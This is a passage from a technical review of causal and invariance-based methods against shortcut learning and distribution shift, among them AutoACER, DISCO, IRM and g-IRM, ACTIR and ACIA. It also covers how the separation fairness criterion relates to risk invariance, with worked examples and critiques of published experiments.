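P(y, v) is hard to estimate directly when there are several attributes of different types. The method instead shuffles the labels among the training cases, which breaks their link with V, and trains a classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of label and attributes from real ones. The classifier's odds that a pair is shuffled estimate the same weight, P(y)P(v)/P(y, v). The penalty replaces MMD with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence that also works for continuous variables.

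In a test on Waterbirds, the background and small black patches were real shortcuts, and ten other attributes affected the label but not the image. The method found both shortcuts and no other attributes in all ten runs. Tests on the raw images did this in one run and missed one of the shortcuts in the other nine. The full method also had the highest AUROC when both shortcuts' correlations with the label were reversed.

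The retinopathy experiment is less convincing. It had one planted shortcut, again black patches, so there was nothing to select. When the shortcut reversed, AUROC was 0.72 with both the weights and the penalty, 0.68 with the weights alone and 0.69 with ordinary training. The paper describes this as a vast improvement, but the 0.72 has a standard error of 0.026, nearly as large as the gain over ordinary training.

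### Using estimated causal effects

Sorting attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones can go wrong, and a single mistake may leave a shortcut untouched. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid the sorting. Their method, AutoACER, estimates how much each attribute affects the label, then trains the model so that changing the attribute changes the prediction by the same amount:

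penalty = average of [(f(x with the attribute) − f(x without it)) − estimated effect]²

The true effect of a spurious attribute is zero, so the penalty directly penalizes violations of counterfactual invariance. It requires edited inputs. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to change wording that indicated the writer's race.

The estimates get worse as the shortcut gets stronger. In the table below, the first two true effects are zero, and the third should be zero too, because changing a writer's race should not change a tweet's sentiment. The columns show how often the attribute matched the label or, in the synthetic text, a hidden cause of the label.

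| Data and spurious attribute | Estimated effect at 50% match | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic text, planted attribute | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Tweets, race of the writer | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Training toward an effect of 0.37 could preserve part of the shortcut. Kumar and colleagues show that in a simple linear model the method can still favour the right classifier if the estimated effects of real causes are sufficiently larger than those of spurious attributes. On the tweets, AutoACER's predictions changed least when the race-related wording changed, and its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training.

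The method is for causal tasks, and Kumar and colleagues say it may not work on anticausal ones. For example, a shadow on an X-ray has no causal effect on pneumonia, since the disease produces the shadow. If a developer listed such shadows among the attributes, a correct estimate of their effect would be zero, and the penalty would train the model to ignore the best evidence of the disease.

### Conditional distance correlation

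MMD compares groups, so it doesn't suit continuous attributes such as age or the angle of a light. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) returns to the conditional penalty with a measure that handles continuous labels and attributes, and several attributes at once.

Kavak and colleagues first describe the problem with a graph called the Standard Anti-Causal Model. The label affects the features directly, and two other kinds of path may connect them. One runs through attributes that the label itself causes, like the word "never" in a contradiction. The other comes from confounding or selection. The difference between a model's predictions for, say, sick and healthy patients then has three parts: a stable effect, an indirect effect through those attributes, and a spurious effect from confounding and selection. Kavak and colleagues prove that the indirect and spurious effects are zero if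 the prediction f is independent of V given the label Y (f ⊥ V | Y), where V includes all the attributes on the unwanted paths. They call such a model causally stable.

Causal stability is a weaker property than counterfactual invariance, so this is consistent with the earlier finding that f ⊥ V | Y does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. For example, the earlier predictor that follows sign A in women and sign B in men is causally stable, and so is a constant predictor. With the graph, a developer can also leave useful consequences of the label out of V, so the model can keep using them.

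To measure dependence, distance correlation looks at pairs of cases. If pairs that differ greatly in V also tend to differ greatly in their predictions, the two are dependent. The conditional version gives more weight to cases with similar labels, so it can handle a continuous label without cutting it into classes:

dCor²(f, V | Y) = dCov²(f, V | Y) / √(dVar²(f | Y) × dVar²(V | Y))

Under mild conditions, this dependence measure is zero only if f and V are independent given Y. Computing it directly for a batch of n cases requires storing n³ numbers, or a billion for 1,000 cases. One version of the method, DISCOₘ, saves memory by using a random fifth of the cases as reference points. The other, sDISCO, rearranges the algebra to use every case as a reference point while storing only about n² numbers.

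Kavak and colleagues compared these with other methods on six datasets. The other methods included CIRCE, another kernel penalty on dependence given the label, and group DRO, which concentrates training on the combinations of label and attribute with the highest loss. The task in dSprites was to predict a shape's vertical position when its horizontal position was the shortcut, and in Blob it was to predict the brightness of one blob when a second blob was the shortcut. The task in YaleB was to predict the pose of a face under misleading lighting, and in FairFace it was to predict sex from photographs in which skin tone was the shortcut. The other two datasets were Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and the shortcut in MultiNLI was negation words. Scores are R², the share of variance explained, for dSprites and Blob; balanced accuracy for YaleB, FairFace and Waterbirds; and worst-group accuracy for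 MultiNLI.

| Method | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.417 | 0.281 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| DISCOₘ | 0.688 | 0.759 | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.751 |
| sDISCO | 0.687 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.760 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.627 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 0.748 | 0.681 | 0.822 | 0.894 | 0.516 |
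| Group DRO | – | – | – | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.755 |
| Ordinary training on unbiased data | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.908 | – |

DISCO's clearest advantages are on dSprites and YaleB, where the attributes are continuous. CIRCE does better on Waterbirds, and group DRO performs about as well as DISCO on MultiNLI. The small differences mean little, since an earlier version of sDISCO, which contained a mathematical error, scored higher on Blob (0.788) than the corrected one. The comparison also omits the weighted MMD penalty, so it does not show whether distance correlation improves on that method. Kavak and colleagues chose each method's settings on unbiased validation data for every dataset except MultiNLI, and a hospital with biased records may not have such data.

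The researchers generated the dSprites images themselves, so they could also move a shape sideways and measure how much the predicted height changed. The average change was 0.058 for sDISCO and 0.064 for CIRCE, so both methods had removed the shortcut to a similar degree. When the researchers changed the true height instead, sDISCO's predictions explained 72% of the variance and CIRCE's explained 59%, so the main difference was that sDISCO's penalty preserved more of the real signal.

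In another test, a shape's size was the label and both of its coordinates were shortcuts. Penalizing only one coordinate reduced the model's reliance on both, but some reliance remained.

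## Learning from several environments when the label is the cause, 2022 to 2026

Penalties and weights of this kind work only for attributes that a developer can name in advance. Often the developer knows only which environment each case came from. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, give the example of a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Its performance varied across 11 clinics in Thailand, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Few developers would have listed all of these beforehand, but they could easily record which clinic took each photograph.

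Many methods are designed to learn a representation φ(X) that is "invariant" across environments, but they differ in what they require to stay the same. Wang and Veitch found that the right requirement depends on the causal structure.

### Three causal structures

They consider environments that differ in only one way. The attribute V affects the features but not the label, and a hidden common cause, U, links V to Y. Only the distribution of U changes:

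Pₑ(X, Y) = Σ P(X, Y | u) Pₑ(u), summing over the values u of U

For example, staff may be more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Clinics may differ in this habit, but retinopathy damages blood vessels in the same way everywhere. Label rates can change here because U can affect Y, whereas they were fixed in the narrow family described for IRM.

Wang and Veitch prove that only three kinds of causal graph fit this description. A counterfactually invariant representation, which depends only on the stable part X*, must satisfy a different condition in each.

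| Structure | Main arrows | Example | Condition on φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | U → Y → X* | Retinopathy from a photograph | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| Confounded outcome | U → Y ← X* | "Helpful" votes from a review | φ(X) ⊥ E |
| Confounded descendant | U → X* → Y | Disease from many medical tests | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) |

The conditions follow from the paths between the environment E and X* or Y. E acts only through U. In the anticausal graph, E reaches X* through Y, so conditioning on Y blocks the path. In the confounded-outcome graph, the arrows on the path from E to X* collide at Y, so X* has the same distribution in every environment without any conditioning. In the confounded-descendant graph, E reaches Y through X*, so P(Y | X*) is the same in every environment.

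The conditions resemble those that Veitch and colleagues derived in 2021, with the environment in place of the attribute. Like the earlier conditions, they are necessary but not sufficient.

### How the wrong condition can favour the shortcut

Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition may increase a model's reliance on V. For example, suppose half of the patients at one hospital and a tenth of those at another have a disease. The stable sign X* matches the diagnosis in 80% of cases at both hospitals, so it is present in 50% of patients at the first and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% at the second. A method that enforces φ(X) ⊥ E must reject X*, because X* carries information about the hospital.

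If V is sex and women make up half of the patients at each hospital, sex satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E exactly, however strongly it predicts the disease. For example, women could make up 90% of the sick at both hospitals, but 10% of the healthy at the first and 46% at the second. The penalty then removes X*, the real evidence, and keeps sex, the shortcut. X* satisfies the anticausal condition, φ(X) ⊥ E given Y, but sex violates it because the share of women among healthy patients differs between the hospitals.

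*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) supports the same condition with a theorem that bounds how well a model can generalize. The bound depends mainly on how much information the representation contains about the environment once the label is known.

A developer can avoid choosing between conditions by editing the inputs. Suppose the developer could edit each photograph to show every possible value of V without changing X*, and trained the model to represent all versions identically. Wang and Veitch prove that this yields the best counterfactually invariant predictor in all three structures. Real edits cover only some of the variation, and some also change X*. Brightening a retinal photograph is probably safe, but changing a bird's colour may make it look like another species.

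### How label shift breaks IRM

IRM, which looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, is a relaxed version of the confounded-descendant condition. It runs into trouble in anticausal tasks when the label rates change. At the two hospitals above, the meaning of a positive sign is

first hospital: P(Y = 1 | X* = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.50 = 0.80

second hospital: P(Y = 1 | X* = 1) = 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

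The disease produces the sign equally often at both hospitals, but no single classifier based on X* is optimal at both, so X* does not satisfy IRM. Even a constant prediction fails, because the best constant is 50% at one hospital and 10% at the other. Wang and Veitch conclude that usually no representation satisfies IRM in an anticausal task with changing label rates.

Their repair, generalized IRM or g-IRM, reweights every environment to a common label distribution P₀. Each case gets the weight

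P₀(Y) / Pₑ(Y)

If P₀ is balanced, sick patients at the second hospital get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and healthy ones 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Among patients with the sign, the sick then count for 0.08 × 5 = 0.40 and the healthy for 0.18 × 0.56 = 0.10. The weighted probability of disease is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, the same as at the first hospital.

The weighting works for any representation φ(X) that meets the anticausal condition. Under that condition, φ(X) has the same distribution given Y in every environment, so a classifier's average loss on each label is also the same. After weighting, the risk in each environment is the average of these per-label losses over P₀, so the same classifier is best in every environment.

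That classifier may still be a poor choice at a new hospital. In the example, it remains 80% accurate at the second hospital, where calling everyone healthy would be right 90% of the time. Wang and Veitch show that the risk can grow at most in proportion to the change in label rates. When the share of sick patients falls from half to a tenth, the share of healthy patients rises by a factor of 1.8, so the risk can grow by at most that factor. The label-shift correction of Lipton and colleagues can then adjust the probabilities, because a classifier that uses only X* meets its assumption. Multiplying the odds by 1/9 turns the 80% probability of illness into the correct 31%.

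In a confounded-descendant task, the best classifier based on X* is the same in every environment. This is not guaranteed in a confounded-outcome task without further assumptions, because U can change how X* relates to the label.

### One experiment, two causal directions

Wang and Veitch tested this with the two-sign task of Kamath and colleagues, where Y, X* and V are each +1 or −1. X* matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. They avoided settings where IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, was already known to fail for other reasons.

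| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training 3 | Training 4 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V matches the label | 90% | 80% | 85% | 95% | 10% |
| First variable is +1 | 10% | 90% | 30% | 70% | 50% |

In the anticausal version, the label was the "first variable" and generated both signs. In the confounded-descendant version, X* was the first variable and generated the label, which then generated V. The next table gives each trained model's log-odds that Y = +1. A model that uses only X* should output ±ln 3, about ±1.10.

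| X* | V | Anticausal, IRMv1 | Anticausal, g-IRM | Confounded descendant, IRMv1 | Confounded descendant, g-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

On the anticausal data, IRMv1 predicts +1 only when both signs are +1, which gives a test accuracy of 42.5%, worse than guessing. The repaired version barely uses V and reaches 75%, the highest accuracy achievable from X*.

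On the confounded-descendant data, the results are reversed. IRMv1 learns exactly the right rule, while g-IRM learns nothing because the reweighting removes the one stable relation in the data. Before reweighting, the chance that Y = +1 when X* = +1 was 75% in every environment. After reweighting, it is 88%, 56%, 82% and 67% in the four training environments.

Developers often balance the labels before applying IRM, and frequently don't document it. Wang and Veitch point out that this step changes which causal structure the method suits.

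In the original Colored MNIST, each label applies to about half of the images in every environment, so the weights are all close to 1 and IRM and g-IRM are practically the same method. P(Y | X*) and P(X* | Y) are also equal, because Y and X* are both balanced. The same data could therefore come from either causal direction, as Kamath and colleagues noted. Testing IRM on Colored MNIST thus could not reveal that it would fail on an anticausal task with changing label rates.

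### A stable part and an adaptable part

A predictor that ignores V discards information that could be useful once V's new relationship to the label is known. In the running example, V matches the label in only 10% of cases after the shortcut reverses, so predicting the opposite of V would be right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for X*.

Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, designed a method, ACTIR, that keeps both kinds of information but separates them. In environment e, its prediction in log-odds is

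fₑ(X) = g(X) + Mₑ h(X)

Here g is the stable part, h contains the features that V influences, and Mₑ is a linear map that can differ between environments. In the running example, g would be ± ln 4 and h would be ±1. Mₑ would be ln 9 in training and −ln 9 after the reversal, so adapting to the new environment would require learning only one number.

ACTIR has to find g and h without knowing V. Since only Mₑ can vary between environments, anything whose relation to the label changes should end up in h. The anticausal graph also implies that g(X) and h(X) are independent given Y, because conditioning on the label blocks the path between X* and the features that V affects. This requires that X* does not influence those features, as when changing the object in a picture leaves the background the same.

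Conditional independence is hard to measure, so the method penalizes a simpler quantity, the size of

average of g(X) × (h(X) − average of h(X) given Y)

This is zero whenever g and h are independent given the label. It can also be zero when they are dependent, because it detects only linear association and because a positive association under one label can cancel a negative one under another. The full training objective adds the risk of g alone, the risk of fₑ, and a gradient penalty like IRMv1's that pushes each Mₑ toward its best value. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that none of this guarantees the correct split.

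The tests of ACTIR used artificial data and Colored MNIST. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of cases in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% at test. The best possible accuracy is 75% without adaptation and about 90% for a model that learns to reverse the shortcut. The comparison methods included MAML, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. The table gives test accuracy in percent, before and after fine-tuning on ten labelled test cases.

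| Method | Artificial, before | Artificial, after | Colored MNIST, before | Colored MNIST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 11.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| IRM | 74.9 | 74.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| MAML | 17.1 | 44.0 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| ACTIR | 74.8 | 89.3 | 70.3 | 85.3 |

On the artificial data, ACTIR did about as well as IRM before adaptation, and adapting it with ten labels brought it close to the best possible performance. On Colored MNIST, Jiang and Veitch chose each method's settings in an environment where the colour matched the label only 20% of the time. The shortcut was already reversed in that environment, and developers can't count on having such data.

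On the tumour-detection benchmark Camelyon17, ACTIR scored 77.7%, IRM 71.6% and ERM 70.8%. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard error of about two to three points. ACTIR's 6.9-point gain over ERM is larger than the standard errors, but baseline scores on this benchmark vary by as much as that gain. Li and colleagues later got 78.3% from ordinary training with a different network.

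PACS contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and each test uses a style missing from the training data. ACTIR beat ERM by about 3 points on paintings, 2 on cartoons and 1 on photographs, but on sketches it scored 62.1%, below ERM's 65.4% and IRM's 65.6%. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training environments were too similar, since paintings, cartoons and photographs all have colour and sketches do not. If colour is equally useful in every training environment, the training data contain no evidence that it is unstable.

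The labels were balanced in PACS but left unbalanced in VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources. On VLCS, ACTIR averaged 76.5%, against 75.6% for ERM and 76.4% for MAML. Modest differences in label rates therefore did little harm, though ACTIR also had little advantage to lose.

Jiang and Veitch also built a case that breaks their assumption, in which the real sign directly altered the feature that carried the shortcut. ACTIR's accuracy fell to 43.5%, while IRM reached 69.6%. Ten labelled examples raised ACTIR's accuracy to 64.2%.

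### Adapting without new labels

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) removes the need for labels from the new environment. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses the stable predictor's predictions as provisional labels and corrects for their errors.

The running example shows how inaccurate guesses can be enough. After the reversal, X* and V agree in 26% of cases, which anyone can count without labels. X* is right 80% of the time. If V matches the true label at rate r, and the two signs are independent given the label, then

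0.26 = 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r

r = 0.10

The method has detected that the shortcut is now reversed, so it can use V accordingly and reach 90% accuracy, although the guesses it was trained on were only 80% accurate. The paper proves that with enough unlabelled data, even a stable predictor barely better than chance suffices.

This requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the label within each environment, a weaker assumption than ACTIR's full causal graph. However, the paper defines stable features by IRM's condition that P(Y | X*) is the same in every environment, and in an anticausal task, a change in label rates breaks that condition.

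### ACIA

Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, proposed Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions (ACIA). The method assumes the graph Y → X ← E, in which the environment alters the features directly, as a hospital's staining procedure alters a tissue slide. It does not require a detailed causal graph or a record of V.

The theory uses measure theory, the general mathematics behind probability. Its "kernels" assign a probability to each outcome given what is known, and are different from the similarity measures of the same name. This lets the theory describe hard interventions, which set a variable regardless of its previous value, and soft ones, which only shift it.

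Behnam and Wang make four assumptions:

- There are finitely many training environments.
- If a spurious feature is correlated with the label in one training environment, it is independent of the label in another.
- Samples are available from the distributions that would result from intervening on the label.
- The representation changes only gradually as the input changes.

The middle two assumptions are hard to meet. Nobody can give a patient a tumour to see how the slide would change, and there is rarely a guarantee that each shortcut is absent from at least one hospital. The paper's own version of Colored MNIST breaks the second of these two assumptions. Even digits are usually red in one environment and usually green in the other, so colour is related to the digit in both.

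ACIA learns in two stages. A low-level representation keeps information about both the label and the environment, and a smaller high-level representation φ should keep only what is stable. Training minimizes the worst risk among the environments plus two penalties. The first is, in the algorithm,

R₁ = Σ ‖average φ(X) given y in e − average φ(X) given y in e′‖, summing over labels y and pairs of environments e, e′

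This penalty enforces part of Wang and Veitch's anticausal condition, φ(X) ⊥ E given Y. It compares only averages, so two distributions with equal means but different shapes incur no penalty. The second penalty, R₂, compares predictions with what an intervention would produce. In practice, adding noise to the input can approximate the intervention.

Behnam and Wang also give a theorem that, if the anticausal condition holds, the loss in a new environment should exceed the worst training loss by no more than sampling error. But this can fail under label shift. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy at every hospital. Its error rate is 12% where a tenth of the patients are sick, 14% where a fifth are and 20% where half are. If only the first two hospitals supplied training data, the error rate at the third exceeds the bound however large the samples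 are. The proof includes a term for remaining differences between environments but assumes that it vanishes, and that assumption would require a limit on how far the label rates can move.

The experiments covered coloured digits, rotated digits, the positions of balls in generated images, and Camelyon17. The table gives accuracy in percent. The best competitor in the first three columns was VREx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments. In the last column, it was LECI, another causal method.

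| Method | Coloured digits | Rotated digits | Ball positions | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 85.0 | 85.5 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ACTIR | 78.5 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 60.5 |
| Best competitor | 95.5 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 65.5 |
| ACIA | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.98 | 84.4 |

The 99.2% on coloured digits is not comparable with the usual Colored MNIST results. In this version, the task is to predict the digit itself, from 0 to 9, and no labels are flipped, so a model can identify the digit in nearly every image from its shape alone.

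In the Camelyon17 comparison, the baselines are too weak to show how much of ACIA's result comes from the causal method. About 57% of the test slides are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would beat six of the ten competing methods, including IRM. ACTIR scored 60.5% here but 77.7% in Jiang and Veitch's experiment, which used a pretrained network and tested on one hospital instead of two. The comparison also leaves out a model trained in the ordinary way. ACIA's 84.4%, which the paper's text gives as 87.0%, may well be a good result.

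### Learning which structure applies

ACIA is only for anticausal tasks, and the two-sign experiment showed how badly a method can do on the wrong structure. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, therefore try to learn the structure along with the representation. Their method, SaCRL, uses the kernel measure HSIC to measure how far a representation violates each of the three conditions, then puts most weight on the condition with the smallest violation. They reason that a representation can meet the right condition and still predict well, but has to discard useful information to meet a wrong one.

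SaCRL recovered the true structure on artificial data and on partly artificial data with a known causal graph. It was also the most accurate of the methods compared on the image benchmarks PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome.

However, a small violation can point to the wrong structure, because the shortcut itself can make the violation small. In the example with two hospitals, sex predicted the disease and met φ(X) ⊥ E exactly, although the task was anticausal. Behnam and Wang's guarantees assume that the environments differ enough to tell the three structures apart, and a developer with data from a few hospitals may be unable to check this.

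## Equal treatment given the true label as a form of robustness, 2022 to 2023

So far the condition f ⊥ V given Y has served as a defence against shortcuts. Researchers who study discrimination had already adopted the same condition because it makes a model's error rates equal across groups of people. In a journal paper published in January 2023, Makar and D'Amour worked out how the two uses are related when the label causes the features.

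### Three fairness criteria and their price

Independence requires a model to flag the same share of every group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected that a lender could satisfy it by matching approval rates across groups, even while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in another. They also objected that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay.

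Their alternative was equalized odds, also called separation. For a yes-or-no prediction, it requires the same true positive and false positive rates in every group, which a perfect predictor achieves. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, that applies only to people with the favourable label, such as borrowers who would repay.

A third criterion, calibration within groups, conditions on the prediction instead of the label. Among people with the same score, the outcome should be equally common in every group (Y ⊥ V given f). The strict form also requires the outcome's frequency to equal the score. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists the first requirement as "sufficiency", alongside independence and separation.

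On a fixed population, a model that must meet such a constraint cannot outperform the best unconstrained model. Hardt and colleagues estimated the loss using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Lending rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One score threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
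| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Independence | 69.8% |

Separation is expensive here because the scores predict default better for some groups than for others. The lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group whose scores are least predictive.

### Why separation keeps the risk constant

Makar and D'Amour accept that separation reduces performance on the training distribution, but they also consider other distributions. They use the pneumonia graph and the family of distributions in which only the link between Y and V changes. Their first proposition is that a predictor that satisfies separation on the training distribution is risk invariant across this family.

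The proof divides the patients into four groups. Let R(v, y) be the average loss among cases with attribute v and label y. These four numbers are the same throughout the family, because the images of women with pneumonia, for example, look the same everywhere and only their share of the patients changes. The risk on a distribution Pₜ is therefore

Rₜ = Σ P(y) [Pₜ(V = 0 | y) R(0, y) + Pₜ(V = 1 | y) R(1, y)], summing over the labels y

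Under separation, predictions have the same distribution in both groups given the label, so R(0, y) = R(1, y). The two shares inside the bracket add up to 1, so the bracket equals this common value whatever the shares are.

The second proposition is that the best risk-invariant predictor satisfies separation. As explained earlier, that predictor is P(Y = 1 | X*), which is optimal on the ideal distribution, where Y and V are independent. It depends only on X*, which is independent of V given Y, so it satisfies separation.

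Requiring separation therefore does not raise the lowest risk a developer can guarantee across the whole family. It still reduces accuracy on the training distribution, from 90% to 80% in the running example. In that example, separation gives higher accuracy after deployment if V matches the label in fewer than 80% of cases.

Makar and D'Amour call the relationship between risk invariance and separation a "practical near-equivalence", because risk invariance does not always imply separation. It does for yes-or-no predictions scored by their error rate. The share of women can vary separately among the sick and the healthy, so the risk stays constant only if women and men have the same error rate among the sick and the same error rate among the healthy. For probabilities scored by the usual logarithmic loss, separation can fail even when the risk is invariant. Suppose a model gives every sick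 woman a 50% probability of disease, and gives half of the sick men 25% and the other half 100%. The average loss is ln 2 in both groups, but the predictions are distributed differently, so separation does not hold.

Real models satisfy separation only approximately. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) shows that the remaining fairness gap limits how much a model's overall rate can change when the mix of groups changes. If a model flags 80% of sick women and 60% of sick men, the share of all sick patients it flags must lie between 60% and 80%, depending on the proportion who are women. This share can change by at most 20 points, which is exactly the fairness gap.

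Label rates can change too. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that separation carries over to a new population when the disease becomes more or less common within each group, as long as the distribution of features given label and group stays the same. The overall risk may change, because sick and healthy patients can have different error rates, but each of these error rates remains equal between groups.

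### Why equal overall rates turn the shortcut around

The third proposition concerns independence. If X* carries any information about the label, the best risk-invariant predictor f* violates independence on every distribution where Y and V are correlated. Its average prediction in group v is

average of f* given v = Σ (average of f* given y) × P(y | v), summing over the labels y

The average output of f* differs between values of y because f* is informative, and the weights P(y | v) differ between groups because Y and V are correlated, so its overall average differs between groups. In the running example, the classifier that follows X* therefore flags 74% of one group and 26% of the other, even though it flags 80% of the sick in both.

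Equalizing these totals requires a stricter standard for the group with V = 1. Suppose a hospital has to flag half of each group. One of the most accurate ways is to flag 68% of the V = 1 patients who have the stable sign and none who lack it, and to flag all the V = 0 patients who have the sign and 32% of those who lack it. Two patients who match on the sign are then treated differently because of V, and the one from the group with more disease is less likely to be flagged.

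| Classifier | Error rate where V matches the label | Error rate where it doesn't | Share flagged, V = 1 and V = 0 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows X* | 20% | 20% | 74% and 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows V | 0% | 100% | 100% and 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Equal overall rates | 46% | 14% | 50% and 50% | 57% | 83% |

The last classifier uses V as a shortcut in the opposite direction. It does badly in training and well after the reversal, so it isn't risk invariant. It also misses 46% of sick people in one group and 14% in the other.

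Independence also provides some stability, but against a different change. Taturyan and colleagues prove that a model satisfies it exactly when the overall share of people it flags stays constant if the mix of groups changes but everything within each group stays the same. That could matter to a hospital planning how many follow-up scans it will need, but a constant number of flags does not indicate how many are correct.

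### Four training methods on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested the propositions on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept patients who definitely had pneumonia or definitely had no abnormal finding, and dropped those with other lung conditions, which can look like pneumonia. This left 21,232 X-ray studies, of which they held out 30% for testing.

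They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, and women made up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The six test distributions kept the 30% rate but varied the share of patients who were either sick women or healthy men, setting it to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

They fine-tuned the same pretrained image network with four methods: ordinary training, an unweighted marginal penalty that encourages independence, the conditional penalty that encourages separation directly, and the weighted marginal penalty, which reweights the data to imitate the ideal distribution.

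Ordinary training had the highest AUROC on data like the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. The unweighted marginal penalty over-corrected, so its network relied on sex in the opposite direction, like the last classifier in the table above. The conditional penalty reduced the reliance on sex but did not remove it. The weighted penalty was the most robust. It did somewhat worse than ordinary training on data like the training data, but better than all the other methods on the test sets least like it.

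Makar and D'Amour measured each network's robustness by the gap between its highest and lowest risk across the six test sets. Networks with a smaller gap also came closer to separation. This pattern did not hold for independence, since the unweighted penalty came closer to it than the weighted penalty did but was less robust.

Surprisingly, the conditional penalty achieved less separation than the weighted one, even though separation is what it targets. The likely reason is the small-batch problem described earlier. In a training batch of 64 images, the conditional penalty for the sick class compared about two men with 17 women, and about one batch in seven contained no sick men. The weighted penalty compared about 42 men with 22 women.

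The measured penalties fit this explanation. The distance between the sexes during training predicted the distance on test data well for the weighted method, but much less reliably for the conditional method. Makar and D'Amour suggest making the same comparison in practice, since the weighted penalty may be the better choice if the conditional one is much larger on validation data than on training data.

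The experiment is a fair demonstration of the theory but a weak basis for ranking the methods. The researchers created the training skew and the test shifts by resampling, which guarantees that the new distributions belong to the assumed family. They trained 30 networks, one for each combination of settings. Their error bars come from resampling the test set, so the bars don't show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

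### Two causal stories with the same statistics

The case for separation depends on the label causing the features. Hardt and colleagues had already proved in 2016, using two scenarios, that one cannot tell from fairness statistics whether it does.

In the first case, V is correlated with the label, and a feature equals the label plus random noise, so the label can be the feature's cause. The most accurate score combines V with the feature, which amounts to profiling. The best score that satisfies separation is the feature alone.

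In the second scenario, the feature is income, which differs between groups and determines how likely a person is to repay a loan. Income alone is now the most accurate score. To satisfy separation, the lender must subtract V from income, so people in the richer group need a higher income for the same score. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

They chose the numbers so that the label, the attribute and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two scenarios, so no test based on these quantities can tell the scenarios apart. But separation means ignoring V in one scenario and adjusting for it in the other. Knowing the features doesn't help either, unless someone knows what the features mean or what caused them.

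### Counterfactual fairness

One response is to define fairness in causal terms. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if their sex, race or other protected attribute had been different. Veitch and colleagues point out that this is counterfactual invariance with V as the protected attribute. By their theorem, a counterfactually fair predictor must therefore satisfy separation in an anticausal task, and independence in a causal task if confounding is the only link between Y and V. They suggest that one could take counterfactual fairness as the basic goal and use the causal graph to choose the statistical criterion, but they leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

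Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended the idea to calibration. They assume that V has no causes among the other variables and that its link to the label is purely spurious.

| How the link between Y and V arises | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| V affects the recorded label but not the true one | Race affects whether a crime leads to prosecution | Independence |
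| Y and V affect who enters the data | Sick people and richer people have more lab tests | Separation |
| X and V affect who enters the data | A bank has repayment records only for its own customers | Calibration within groups |

The CheXpert experiment belongs in the second row because the researchers selected patients by diagnosis and sex. In the third row, the path from V to the label is V → selected ← X* → Y. Selecting on the collider opens this path, and conditioning on X* closes it, so people with the same X* have the same outcome rate in both groups.

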